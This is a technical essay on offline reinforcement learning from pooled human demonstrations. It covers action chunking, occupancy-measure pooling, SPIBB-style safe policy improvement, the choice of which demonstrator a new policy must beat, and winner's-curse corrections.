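Conflicting strategies are still a problem for a multimodal model. It can learn that drivers should go left or right but not straight ahead, and then choose left at one step and right at the next. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Diffusion Policy*, which introduced a method that turns random noise into actions through repeated small corrections. In one task, a robot could go around either side of a T-shaped block to push it. Two earlier methods favoured one side, and a third represented both sides but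 failed to commit to either. Chi and colleagues explain that a model that samples each action independently may alternate between two valid routes and move jerkily.

Their method predicts a sequence of actions, now usually called a chunk, and carries out several of them before predicting again. It went left and right about equally often, and kept to one side within each run. This consistency is probably partly because the robot's position soon shows which way it is going, which isn't true of drivers who return to the middle of the road. Acting for eight steps before predicting again worked best on most tasks, since a robot that waits longer to predict again reacts too slowly to surprises.

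Chunks alone don't prevent averaging. A regression model that predicts five steps at once can average five steps to the left and five to the right into five steps straight ahead. The policy also still has to choose a side at the start of each chunk. If one chunk covered two obstacles, the policy would make three independent draws in a run with five obstacles instead of five, and would keep to one side a quarter of the time instead of a sixteenth. *SEAM* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in robots, where consecutive chunks start from independent random noise and may follow incompatible strategies. *Conditional Trajectory Peaks* (2026) tries to solve it by matching each newly predicted route with the one already under way, but new evidence can still overturn the earlier choice.

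Another remedy is to carry some history from one chunk to the next. *WarmPrior* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts each new prediction near the robot's recent actions, or near the model's own earlier forecast, instead of from fresh noise. Adding more noise to that starting point makes the policy more varied but less committed. With the forecast version, success on robomimic's nut task rose from 65.9% to 72.7% with data from operators of mixed skill, but only from 86.7% to 88.1% with data from proficient operators. We would expect a larger gain on the mixed data if carrying history forward helped a policy stick to one person's way of doing the task. But on a harder two-arm task, the gains were 8.0 points with the mixed data and 9.2 with the proficient data. Kang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to an easier path from the starting noise to the finished action.

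## Does the pooled policy perform as well as the people did on average?

In principle, a pooled policy can earn exactly the demonstrators' average return, even if it weaves between obstacles or removes drips at odd times. The average return depends only on how often each action occurs in each state, and pooling can preserve those frequencies even when it mixes different people's actions within a run. This is the best argument for pooling. In practice, a policy estimated from logs can do much worse or much better than the people who produced them.

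### Why equal visits mean equal returns

The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the expected number of times that a trajectory includes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts as γ^t. If r(s, a) is the average reward for that action in that state, the expected return is

ρ = Σ r(s, a) μ(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Two ways of acting with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return.

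For example, the nurses with the drips and their pooled policy both average nine checks with the drip left in and one removal. If they lose a point for each check with the drip left in, they lose the same number of points on average.

In the 2022 paper that contains this example, Laroche and colleagues prove that such a policy exists in general. However the demonstrators behave, and however much they remember within a trajectory, the state-based policy

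π̃(a | s) = μ(s, a) / μ(s)

has the same occupancy measure as they do. Here μ(s) is the total for state s over all actions.

The proof is a kind of bookkeeping. Every visit to a state s′ is either the start of a trajectory or an arrival from an earlier state and action, so

μ(s′) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ μ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

where p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. This holds whoever is acting, because the next state depends only on s and a. By the definition of π̃, we can replace μ(s, a) with μ(s) π̃(a | s). The equation then describes how often a person following π̃ would visit each state. When γ is below 1, it has only one solution, because substituting the equation into itself spells out the visits under π̃ step by step, with a remainder that shrinks towards zero. The demonstrators and π̃ therefore visit each state equally often. They also choose actions there in the same proportions,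 so every state-action pair matches too.

The theorem covers a mixture of demonstrators. If person i produces a share wᵢ of the trajectories, the mixture's occupancy measure is Σ wᵢ μᵢ(s, a), and its return is Σ wᵢ ρ(πᵢ), the average return over the logged trajectories.

That average depends on which doctor treated which patients. In the earlier example, the senior and junior doctors treated 200 patients in total, and 41 died. Under a pooled policy, an average of 41 of the same 200 would also die, provided the state records how severe each case is. If a coin toss had assigned each patient to a doctor, the expected number of deaths would have been 42.5, because the senior doctor would have seen fewer of the severe cases.

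Without discounting, the theorem also requires every run to end. Suppose the checks continue forever, and half the nurses remove the drip at the first check while the other half never do. A state-based policy eventually removes every drip if it has any chance of removing one at each check, and otherwise removes none, so it can't match the nurses. Hospital stays end, so this is rarely a practical problem.

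The equality between the pooled policy and the people's average depends on four other conditions:

- The state includes everything that affects the next state and the reward.
- The return is a sum of rewards from individual steps.
- The counts weight people by how often they visit each state, with discounting if the return is discounted.
- There are enough data to estimate the resulting probabilities.

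The pooled policy can do worse than the drivers did on average if the state omits the side on which they passed the previous obstacle. Suppose one point is deducted for each change of side between consecutive obstacles. Neither driver ever changes sides, so they lose nothing. In a run with five obstacles, the pooled policy has four opportunities to change sides and takes half of them on average, so it loses an average of two points. Adding the previous side to the state makes the returns equal again.

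The second condition excludes limits on individual runs. For example, if a hospital forbids leaving a drip in past the fifteenth check, the nurses never break the rule, but the pooled policy breaks it for 21% of patients.

### Weighting people by their visits

Suppose two robot operators each make 100 attempts to pick up a nut and fit it over a rod. Operator A picks up and fits the nut every time. Operator B picks it up only 10 times and never fits it. If a fitted nut is worth 1 point, A averages 1 and B averages 0, so the mean return is 0.5.

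| State | A's visits | A's successful actions | B's visits | B's successful actions | Pooled probability | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on the table | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Nut in the gripper | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.909 | 0.5 |

The pooled policy succeeds with probability 0.55 × 0.909 = 0.5, as the theorem predicts. The equal-weight average of the two operators' policies succeeds with probability 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275. This average gives B's policy half the weight when a nut is in the gripper, although B was hardly ever in that position.

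The equal-weight average can also be too high. Suppose A picks up the nut in only 10% of attempts but always fits it, while B always picks it up but never fits it. Their mean return is 0.05. Pooled counts give the same value, 0.55 × 0.0909 = 0.05, but the equal-weight average is still 0.275. A reference that is too high leads an analyst to reject real improvements. It is more dangerous for the reference to be too low, because the analyst may then accept a policy that performs worse than the operators did. In the original example, a new policy worth 0.3 would beat the equal-weight average but be much worse than the operators' mean.

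An analyst may still want everyone to count equally when some people logged many more trajectories than others. The analyst can weight each person's trajectories by one over the number that person logged, then pool the weighted counts. This gives the return of a mixture that draws each person equally often. Averaging the finished policies does not give that return.

### Why discounting changes the counts

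Ordinary counts can be wrong even for one demonstrator who does the same thing every time. Suppose that a person waits for nine steps and then stops, which earns 1 point and ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.9, the point is worth 0.9^9 = 0.387. The logs contain one stop for every ten decisions, so ordinary counting gives a stopping probability of 0.1. The resulting policy is worth

0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.526

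which is 36% too much. The average stopping time is right, but a reward that comes a few steps early gains more from discounting than a reward that comes equally late loses.

Discounting the counts as well fixes this. Laroche and colleagues weight an action at step t by γ^t. The single stop then counts as 0.387 and all ten decisions together as 6.51, so the stopping probability is about 0.059. A policy that stops with that probability at every step is worth exactly 0.387.

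The direction of the error depends on the reward for stopping. If stopping loses a point instead of earning one, the person's return is −0.387, and ordinary counts give a reference policy with a return of −0.526. A new policy with a return of −0.45 would then look like an improvement even though it is worse than the person.

The error is small when runs are short relative to the discount horizon. With γ at 0.99, the two values are 0.914 and 0.917 for a stop after nine steps, but 0.370 and 0.503 for a stop after 99 steps. The difference could matter in a setting like the septic shock study, where stays last up to 120 hours. The correct reference also depends on the discount factor, so an analyst who tries two discount factors, as that study did, would need to estimate a reference for each.

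Simão and colleagues use ordinary counts in their formula for the estimated reference, which is fine for the case they consider. A single state-based policy chooses its actions in the same proportions at every step, so early and late visits both estimate the same probabilities. A group of people doesn't have this property, even if each of them follows a state-based policy, because the mix of people in a given state may change over the course of a run. (The nut example avoids the problem because everyone who picks up the nut does so at the same step.)

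### From an equal average to a guarantee

Laroche and colleagues use their theorem to extend SPIBB's guarantee to logs from many people. They note that most analyses of offline learning assume a single state-based behaviour policy, and give healthcare, where different doctors follow the same patient, as a case in which the assumption is generally false. Their argument splits the gap between the new policy and the people's average into three parts:

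1. the difference between the new policy and the estimated pooled policy
2. the difference between the estimated pooled policy and the exact one
3. the difference between the exact pooled policy and the people's average

The third part is zero by the occupancy theorem. The first two are the same differences that arise with a single demonstrator, so existing results bound them. The argument also covers people whose policy changes from one trajectory to the next, if we treat each trajectory as the work of a different person.

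Those existing results come from Simão and colleagues. Suppose that an algorithm guarantees a loss of at most ζ with confidence 1 − δ when it knows the reference. With an estimated reference, they prove that the confidence becomes 1 − (δ + 2δ′) and the margin becomes

ζ + [2R / (1 − γ)] × √[ (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2N ]

where R is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of trajectories, and δ′ is the additional chance of error that the analyst accepts.

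N counts trajectories rather than steps because the steps within a trajectory depend on one another. A few patients with very long stays can supply thousands of hours of data that all reflect the same unusual course of illness. In the septic shock study, N would be 3,608, the number of patients, however long each stayed. The trajectories also have to be independent of one another. We may learn a lot about five clinicians from 500 stays they handled, but those stays aren't a sample of 500 clinicians.

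No setting of the algorithm can remove the extra term. Even a version of SPIBB so cautious that it never changes its estimated reference will still copy the errors in that estimate. Simão and colleagues point out that if the term could be removed, an analyst could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to do even better than that policy.

Like SPIBB's own bound, the extra term is far too large to use directly. On the 25-square grid, with δ′ = 0.05 and 1,000 trajectories, it is about 15.8, although no return can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 25 million trajectories. The formula is more useful for showing how the error changes. Quadrupling the number of trajectories halves it, and doubling the number of states increases it by about 40%. An analyst who adds details to the state to make it sufficient therefore needs more data to estimate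 the policy.

The proof is also less rigorous than the formula suggests, even for a single demonstrator. One step compares the visits the estimated policy would make with the visits in the logs. Simão and colleagues argue that the two should be closer than if the logs were independent of the estimate, because the estimate comes from those logs. This is plausible, but they don't derive it.

Another step is harder to carry over to a group. Simão and colleagues treat the estimated policy as a possible source of the data because it makes the logs at least as likely as the true reference does. That holds if the reference is a state-based policy, but not if it is a mixture of people. For example, if each driver keeps to one side throughout ten runs past five obstacles, the mixture is 16 times as likely as the pooled policy to produce each run, and about a trillion times as likely to produce all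 ten.

Laroche and colleagues nevertheless treat the logs as if the pooled policy had produced them, because the expected visits are the same. The equality of average returns doesn't depend on this step, but the step makes it less certain how far a finite set of logs may stray from that average, and therefore exactly how large the margin is. With many trajectories, the difference probably matters little, since the discounted counts approach the correct values whoever produced the trajectories.

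### How much does estimation cost?

Simão and colleagues used a single policy to generate each dataset, so their experiments show how much performance is lost through estimation alone. They first tested random problems with 50 states and four actions, using between 10 and 2,000 trajectories and repeating each setting 250,000 times. The estimated policy performed slightly worse than the true one with few trajectories but soon caught up as the number increased.

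Surprisingly, SPIBB did slightly better on average with the estimated reference than with the true one. A possible explanation given in the paper is that the new policy benefits when the estimate happens to favour a good action, while the algorithm can often steer away from states where it happens to favour a bad one. But with few trajectories, the worst 1% of results were clearly worse with the estimate, and it took about 100 trajectories for them to catch up.

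Estimating the policy reduced performance more in the helicopter task, where the state is a continuous position and velocity. The flight ends with a reward between −1 and 10, depending on whether the helicopter goes too fast and how close it gets to a target corner. The table shows average returns. Soft-SPIBB is a variant that limits the total change to the policy in each state, with larger penalties for changes to actions with little data.

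| Policy | 3,000 recorded steps | 10,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| True reference | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Neural network's estimate of it | 1.47 | 1.88 |
| Estimate from softened counts | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| SPIBB with the true reference | 2.85 | 3.34 |
| SPIBB with the neural estimate | 2.29 | 2.97 |
| Soft-SPIBB with the neural estimate | 2.48 | 3.30 |

The neural estimate, or clone, performed 35% worse than the original policy with 3,000 steps of data and 17% worse with 10,000. With the smaller dataset, SPIBB raised the return by 0.02 over the original policy, from 2.27 to 2.29. An analyst who knew only the clone's return of 1.47 would think the gain was 0.82.

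The estimate from softened counts hardly improved when the dataset more than tripled in size. It blends the actions from nearby states, and adding examples doesn't remove that blurring. A similar problem could arise on a ward if an analyst groups patient-hours that clinicians treat differently for good reason.

### An experiment with human players

In *Safe Policy Learning from Observations*, Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus (2018) built a pooled baseline from crowdsourced recordings of non-experts playing four Atari video games. They used a three-stage method, Rerouted Behavior Improvement, to look for a policy that would reliably beat the players' average.

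In the first stage, a neural network is trained on everyone's games together to predict the logged action from the screen. The researchers call the result the average behaviour. It would be the pooled policy if the actions were counted separately for each state instead.

In the second stage, another network learns to predict the rest of the return from the current screen and action. Training it on what the players went on to score is simple but introduces a bias. The player who took an action usually also took the ones that followed, so the network estimates the return if a similar player continues, not if the pooled policy takes over.

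Estimating an action's value from the returns that each player obtained can mislead. Suppose a strong player always goes left at a junction, which loses 0.1 points, and a weak player always goes right, which loses nothing. Both routes lead to the same place, where the strong player scores 1 point and the weak player scores 0. The logged returns are therefore 0.9 for left and 0 for right. But the pooled policy would average 0.5 points from that place, so for it left is worth 0.4 and right 0.5. Shifting probability towards left would make the pooled policy worse. SPIBB avoids this particular error because it calculates values from the estimated transitions instead of the players' returns.

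Sarafian and colleagues tested for the problem in a simulated taxi game. Their estimate nearly always ranked the actions in a similar order to the true values under the pooled policy, and the agreement weakened only when the discount factor was close to 1. However, each artificial driver acted perfectly in half of the states and mostly at random in the other half. These drivers probably differed less in overall skill than human players do, so the test may understate the bias.

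The third stage improves the pooled policy β while limiting how much the probability of each action can change:

c_min ≤ π(a | s) / β(a | s) ≤ c_max

This is the reroute constraint. With limits of 0.5 and 1.5, an action's probability can fall or rise by at most half. The constraint limits ratios because value estimates for rare actions are unreliable. The standard error of an action's estimated value is proportional to 1/√(N(s) β(a | s)), so if returns are equally variable, an action that makes up 4% of the decisions in a state has four times the error of one that makes up 64%.

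In each state, the algorithm first gives every action its minimum probability. It then gives the remainder to the action with the highest estimated value until that action reaches its maximum, moves on to the next best, and so on. For the four actions used earlier to illustrate SPIBB, the result is:

| Action | Estimated value | Pooled probability | Minimum | Maximum | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
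| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The estimated value rises from 2.6 to 3.0, the same as with SPIBB. Unlike SPIBB, the reroute constraint doesn't depend on the number of examples, so the probability of action 4 can rise to 0.3 even if the logs contain only two examples. But the constraint never introduces an action that nobody took, since any multiple of zero is zero.

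These were the final scores in the four games:

| Policy | Ms. Pac-Man | Qbert | Montezuma's Revenge | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 3,024 | 3,401 | 1,436 | 634 |
| Cloned average behaviour | 1,519 | 8,562 | 1,761 | 678 |
| Reroute, limits 0.5 and 1.5 | 1,550 | 12,123 | 2,379 | 709 |
| Reroute, limits 0 and 2 | 1,565 | 14,494 | 473 | 675 |
| Limit on total change only | 1,352 | 5,089 | 390 | 573 |

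The version with limits of 0.5 and 1.5 beat the clone in every game. The gains in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders were small, but in another set of scores in the appendix, the Space Invaders policy scored slightly lower than the clone (625 against 636). The gains in Qbert and Montezuma's Revenge were large in both sets.

The lower limit seems to be important. When the algorithm could remove an action entirely, the score in Montezuma's Revenge fell to about a quarter of the clone's. Sarafian and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to the algorithm eliminating good actions that it had wrongly valued. The method in the last row could move up to a quarter of the probability in each state to any action, however rare, and it did worse than the clone in all four games. The researchers say that a single badly valued state can ruin a game.

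### Why did the clone beat the people at Qbert?

If the four conditions had held, the clone would have matched the players' average score. It scored half the average in Ms. Pac-Man and two and a half times the average in Qbert. Sarafian and colleagues suggest that good games of Qbert tend to last longer, so good players have more influence on the average behaviour.

Good players have more influence on an exact pooled policy, but this can't raise its average score above the players' average. For example, a game might have a single state and pay one point per turn. If a strong player has a 10% chance of losing on each turn and a weak player has a 50% chance, their games last 10 and 2 turns on average, for a mean score of 6. If they play equally many games, the strong player makes 10 of every 12 decisions in the logs because their games are longer. Two of those 12 decisions lose, so the pooled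 policy loses with probability 1/6 on each turn and averages exactly 6 points. If both players had equal weight, it would have a 30% chance of losing on each turn and average only 3.3 points, so the strong player's extra weight is needed to match the players' average.

Nor does discounting explain the result. The score is an undiscounted total, so counting every decision equally is the right way to weight them.

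Game length could still matter because the neural network doesn't keep a separate count for each screen. What it learns from the many screens in long games may carry over to similar screens in short ones, where weak players made most of the decisions. The clone would then play more like the strong players than it would under exact pooling. This is a possible version of the researchers' explanation, but it depends on how the network generalises, not on averaging. It also doesn't explain why the clone did so badly at Ms. Pac-Man, where good games presumably last longer too.

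People react to what they saw a moment ago, so the researchers trained the clone to predict the action the player took a tenth of a second later. This could give the clone faster reactions than the players had. The clone also played in a different simulator, which processed only one frame in four, and for each game the researchers chose the frame timing that gave the best score. Either choice could raise the clone's score above the human average, although the paper doesn't measure how much each contributed.

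The human average is uncertain as well. For Montezuma's Revenge, it is 1,436 in one set of scores and 946 in the other.

Ms. Pac-Man is the more worrying result for a promise of improvement. The improved policy scored 1,550 against the clone's 1,519, so it passed a test against the estimated baseline, but the people whose games it learned from averaged 3,024.

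## When the demonstrators differ, whose performance should the new policy have to beat?

Even a perfectly estimated pooled policy can be an undemanding reference. Suppose that three people do the same job on similar cases. Their average returns are 90, 60 and 30 points, and they supply 20%, 30% and 50% of the logged trajectories. The pooled reference then earns

0.2 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 51

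A new policy worth 52 beats this reference, but it is 38 points worse than the best person and 8 points worse than the middle one. If it took over all the work, the overall average would rise by one point, but the cases the best person would have handled would average 38 points lower.

The standard also depends on how many trajectories each person supplied. If the best demonstrator had supplied half of them and the weakest a fifth, the reference would earn 69 and the same policy would fall 17 points short, even though nobody's skill had changed. A laboratory that hires novices to enlarge its dataset therefore lowers the standard its robot has to meet.

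The theory of safe policy improvement doesn't determine which reference to use. Thomas and colleagues let the user pick any minimum return, so the user could choose 51 or 90.

### The candidates

| Reference | Return to beat | When it makes sense | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean | 51 | The policy would take over all the work, and staffing hasn't changed | Trajectories, without names |
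| Current staff mix | 75, if the best person now does 60% of the work and the weakest 10% | Staffing has changed since the logs began | Who acted, and everyone's current share of the work |
| Person being replaced | 90, 60 or 30 | The policy would take over one job or shift | That person's trajectories |
| Best demonstrator | 90 | The best person could realistically do the work instead | Enough comparable trajectories to identify the best |
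| Every demonstrator at once | 90 if all face the same cases | Nobody's patients should be worse off on average | Enough trajectories to test each comparison |
| State-wise maximum | 95 in an example below | People have different strengths and could hand over to one another | Each person's expected return from each state |

The best argument for the pooled mean is that it describes what would happen without the new policy. It also uses all the data. If staffing has changed since the logs were recorded, an analyst can weight each trajectory by the person's current share of the work divided by their share of the logs. In the example in the table, the best person's trajectories would get a weight of 3 and the weakest person's a weight of 0.2. If everyone's returns are equally variable, 1,000 trajectories weighted this way give an estimate about as precise as 470 unweighted ones. The weighted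 estimate assumes that everyone still performs as they did in the logs.

The person being replaced is often the most natural comparison. A policy worth 52 gains 22 points on the weakest person's shift and loses 38 on the best person's. But the analyst has to estimate the replaced person's policy from a fraction of the logs. With a fifth of the trajectories, the additional margin that Simão and colleagues derive for an estimated reference is 2.2 times as large. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, confirmed that the safety bounds require huge datasets even when the logs aren't split by person. They also showed that the original safety proof for Soft-SPIBB, the variant that did well in the helicopter task, doesn't hold, and developed a version with a valid proof.

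Colleagues' logs can still help, because the transition probabilities don't depend on who acts. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) analyses imitation of experts who weigh several objectives differently. Its lower bound on the error has one part for states the experts share and another for states only one of them visits. More data from colleagues can reduce only the first part.

Requiring the new policy to beat the best demonstrator can be too strict. If the best demonstrator's performance is worth 90, an analyst using this standard would reject a policy worth 80, even if that policy were a large improvement on current practice and the best demonstrator had no time to take more cases.

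If everyone faces the same cases, beating every demonstrator means beating the best one. The two standards differ when the policy has to match each person on that person's own cases. The senior doctor described earlier lost 25 of 100 patients, and the junior doctor lost 16 of 100. A policy that lost 28% of severe cases and 13% of mild ones would match both totals on the same patients. It would do better than either doctor with severe cases but worse than either with mild ones, so even this standard only guarantees performance on average.

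### Following whoever would do best from here

Suppose the three people's cases come in two equally common kinds. The best person averages 100 on the first kind and 80 on the second, while the middle person averages 30 and 90. Sending the first kind to the best person and the second to the middle person would average (100 + 90) / 2 = 95, compared with 90 for the best person alone.

The state-wise maximum extends this idea to every moment of a trajectory:

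f_max(s) = maxᵢ Vᵢ(s)

Vᵢ(s) is the average return that person i would get from state s to the end. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) proposed this benchmark for learning from several imperfect policies, which it calls oracles.

One way to reach the benchmark is to follow, in each state, the person with the highest value there. If that person continued to the end, the expected return would be f_max(s). After each action, though, the policy can switch to someone whose value in the new state is at least as high, so switching never lowers the expected return. The policy therefore can't do worse than the best person. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, one oracle always goes left and another always goes right. Each earns 1/2, but switching once earns 3/4 and switching twice earns 1. Picking the better oracle overall would miss these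 gains, because the two are tied.

The benchmark policy that Cheng and colleagues prefer looks one action ahead. It takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected f_max in the next state. The difference matters for the two robot operators with opposite strengths, A who grasps the nut only a tenth of the time and B who never fits it. With the nut on the table, A's value is 0.1 and B's is 0, so a policy that follows the highest value copies A and earns 0.1. Looking ahead, a nut in the gripper is worth 1, because A would fit it. The look-ahead policy therefore copies B's grasp and then A's fitting, and earns 1. (Cheng and colleagues show that in other problems the simpler rule does better.)

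Their algorithm, MAMBA, learns such a policy by trial and error:

1. The current policy acts until a random moment, when a randomly chosen oracle takes over and finishes the run.
2. The outcome updates the estimate of that oracle's values.
3. The current policy then makes a complete run by itself.
4. The algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to more than the highest estimated oracle value.

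Adding weaker oracles to the best one often improved learning in simulated control tasks where the oracles were partly trained neural networks. The benefit was smaller in more complex tasks, where the algorithm had to learn more value functions from the same number of runs.

MAMBA is hard to use with human logs because a hospital can't let an unfinished policy treat a patient and then call in a random doctor. Ordinary logs contain handovers at shift changes, but not at random moments. They may also contain little evidence of how the best doctor would handle states that doctor usually avoids, so estimates for those states are partly guesses. Taking the maximum of several such estimates tends to select one that is too high.

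Later methods need less interaction or weaker assumptions, but they still require live or simulated runs. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023) selects which oracle to consult instead of drawing one at random. In *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles*, Hussing, Kearns and colleagues (2024) need only reasonably accurate value estimates for the original policies. They prove that following a policy whose value is close to the highest at every step gives about the same return as the best single policy, or more. Small errors can erase any gain beyond that. In one of their 100-step examples, a tiny error in the starting values can reduce the return from about 98 to zero.

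*Offline Imitation Learning from Multiple Baselines with Applications to Compiler Optimization* (Marinov, Agarwal and Trofin, 2024) presents an algorithm that learns without live interaction. It takes runs by every baseline policy on every starting case, keeps the run with the highest reward for each case, and trains a policy to imitate those runs. This works for compilers because several policies can process the same program, but three doctors can't each treat the same patient from the same starting point. Marinov and colleagues also assume that repeating the same actions gives the same result. Patients can respond differently to the same treatment, so the run with the highest reward would be chosen partly because of luck.

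Their benchmark is the best baseline for each starting case, without switching partway through. To explain why, they give an example where one person always goes left twice, another always goes right twice, and both earn half a point. Going left then right might earn 1 point and right then left 0, or the other way round. If the logs record only total rewards, they look the same either way, so no algorithm can tell which switch would help.

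### Promising improvement over a chosen reference

SPIBB's guarantee compares the new policy with the one that collected the data. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) points out that this comparison can be meaningless, for example when a robot's data come from a different task. Its method, ARMOR, accepts any reference policy, even one whose actions never appear in the data.

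ARMOR uses every model of the environment that fits the logs nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It scores each candidate policy by its smallest improvement over the reference across those models, and returns the candidate with the highest score. The reference itself scores zero, so the winner scores at least zero. If the true environment is among the models, the new policy can't be worse than the reference.

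Choosing a reference can therefore change which policy the method learns, as well as which policies pass. Suppose that two models fit the logs and predict these returns:

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate P | 40 | 40 |
| Candidate Q | 30 | 70 |
| Reference A | 20 | 65 |
| Reference B | 35 | 35 |

Q beats reference A by at least 5 points, while P could be 25 points worse than A. P beats reference B by 5 points, while Q could be 5 points worse than B. ARMOR therefore selects Q when the reference is A and P when it is B, even though the logs are the same.

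ARMOR's guarantee of doing no worse than the reference policy holds even if the logs don't contain the situations and actions that the reference would produce. But ARMOR must be able to query the reference for its action in any state. If the reference is a busy surgeon, an analyst will usually have to substitute a clone trained on the surgeon's logs, and the guarantee then applies to the clone. The guarantee also assumes an exact solution, whereas the practical version uses neural networks to solve the problem approximately.

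Competing with a policy better than the reference requires coverage. A standard measure, C(π), is the largest ratio between how often policy π visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the logs. The best of the three people supplied 20% of the trajectories, so every pair appears in the pooled logs at least a fifth as often as in hers, and C for her policy is at most 5. For any demonstrator, C is at most one divided by that person's share of the trajectories.

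Pooled logs might therefore be enough to compete with the 90-point person, even if they don't name the demonstrators. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), pessimistic algorithms, which assume the worst where data are thin, can compete with any policy that the data cover well. *A Tutorial* (2025) makes a similar coverage assumption but sets a lower target, a policy comparable to the behaviour policy, which for the three people would mean 51 points.

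ARMOR's bound on the shortfall relative to a chosen competitor is proportional to √C(competitor) + √C(reference). With the pooled policy as the reference, this sum is at most √5 + 1, or about 3.2, when the competitor is the best person, and 2 when it is the pooled policy itself. Getting the same bound against the best person therefore takes up to about 2.6 times as much data. The bound's constant is unspecified and could make the total amount of data impractical. The comparison holds only if the state is sufficient and the logs contain a reward for every step.

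*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) presents a version of ARMOR that needs only each trajectory's total reward and coverage of the best policy. This seems to conflict with the example of the two people who always go left or always go right, probably because the analysis assumes that all trajectories come from one policy. A single state-based policy that chose each side half the time would also produce runs that mix left and right, and comparing their totals would show which switch helps. The two people never produce those runs, so pooling their logs can make the data look more informative than it is.

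Users of some algorithms adopt a reference without noticing. TD3+BC, a common offline method, penalises actions that are far from the logged ones. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) shows that this is equivalent to penalising distance from the mean logged action in each state. For the two drivers, one steering 20 degrees left and the other 20 degrees right, the mean action is to drive straight at the obstacle.

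Choi and colleagues instead train a chain of policies, each using the one before it as a reference to stay close to. On nine simulated locomotion tasks, a chain of four averaged 79.9 over a middle range of settings, compared with 41.9 for TD3+BC. These higher scores don't show that a moving reference is better, because in a matched test, moving the reference at each stage scored 0.7 points lower on average than keeping the first learned policy as the reference throughout. The final policy may also end up far from anything the demonstrators did.

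### When the best demonstrator is only the luckiest

An analyst who wants to use the best demonstrator first has to find out who that is. Suppose that 20 people are equally good, with a true mean return of 50, and that each person's estimated mean has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 5. The highest of 20 such estimates is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the apparent best person scores about

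50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59

In about 40% of such datasets, the top person's own 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 50.

If the analyst sets the minimum return at 59, a policy worth 55 will fail even though it is better than all 20 people. If the analyst instead uses a copy of the top person's policy as the reference, a policy worth 50 can satisfy the guarantee while everyone expects at least 59.

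When people differ, *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates three errors that an analyst might care about. Suppose the best person's true mean is 55, but the analyst selects someone with a true mean of 52 and an estimate of 61. The estimate is 9 points above the selected person's true mean and 6 points above the best person's. The 3-point difference between the two true means is regret, the loss from selecting the wrong person.

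Held-out data can remove the bias in the selected person's estimate. The analyst chooses the person using half of each demonstrator's trajectories and estimates that person's return from the other half. In the example with 20 people, the estimate would then average 50, but its standard error would rise from 5 to about 7. Cross-fitting repeats the process with the halves swapped and averages the results. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting gave the least biased estimates when the options were similar. The uncorrected estimate did best when the options differed greatly, and using all the data was best for choosing among them.

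The same problem affects the search for a new policy. Thomas and colleagues note that testing two candidates on the same data can double the chance of wrongly approving one, so their algorithm reserves separate trajectories for a single final test.

An analyst can also keep all the data and calculate lower bounds that hold for all 20 people simultaneously. With the simplest correction, each 95% bound is 2.81 standard errors below the estimate instead of 1.64. The bound for the person who appears best then falls from about 51, which is wrongly above the true mean, to about 45. This correction lowers the bounds by the same amount even when one person is clearly ahead. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, offer a correction that adapts to the amount of selection bias and allows the estimates to depend on one another, as they probably would for doctors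 who share a ward.

Another option is to pull every estimate towards the group average, more strongly when the data are noisy. The result depends on how much the analyst assumes the demonstrators truly differ. *Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) derives an exact formula for the bias of such an estimate when it is for the most extreme result.

None of these corrections accounts for differences in the cases each demonstrator handles. The junior doctor, who had fewer deaths overall but did worse with both kinds of patient, would probably still look better in held-out data, because the junior's patients there would also be mostly mild cases. The analyst first has to compare the doctors on the same mix of cases. If half of the patients were severe cases, the senior doctor would lose 17.5% of them overall and the junior 25%.

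The adjustment reverses the ranking but makes the comparison less precise. The junior doctor treated only 20 severe cases, which now carry half the weight, so the standard error of that doctor's death rate rises from 3.7 to 5.7 percentage points. The adjusted difference between the doctors is 7.5 points, with a standard error of 6.7. With 100 patients per doctor, the analyst still couldn't be confident which doctor to use as the reference.

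## Can a pooled policy serve as the safe starting point for exploration?

Most of the methods described so far learn from fixed logs, but a robot can also explore, learning by trying things out. Some of what it tries may be dangerous, so algorithms that must stay within a safety limit throughout learning start from a policy that is already safe and then change it. A pooled human policy can be that starting policy if the limit applies to the average across runs and the people were comfortably within it on average. But the pooled policy can break a limit that applies to every run, even if none of the people ever did.

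### Why exploration needs slack

These algorithms give each step a cost as well as a reward. For a robot arm, the cost might count hard bumps against its surroundings. Write J(π) for the expected total cost of a trajectory under policy π, and τ for the limit. A constrained Markov decision process then asks for the policy that

maximises ρ(π) subject to J(π) ≤ τ

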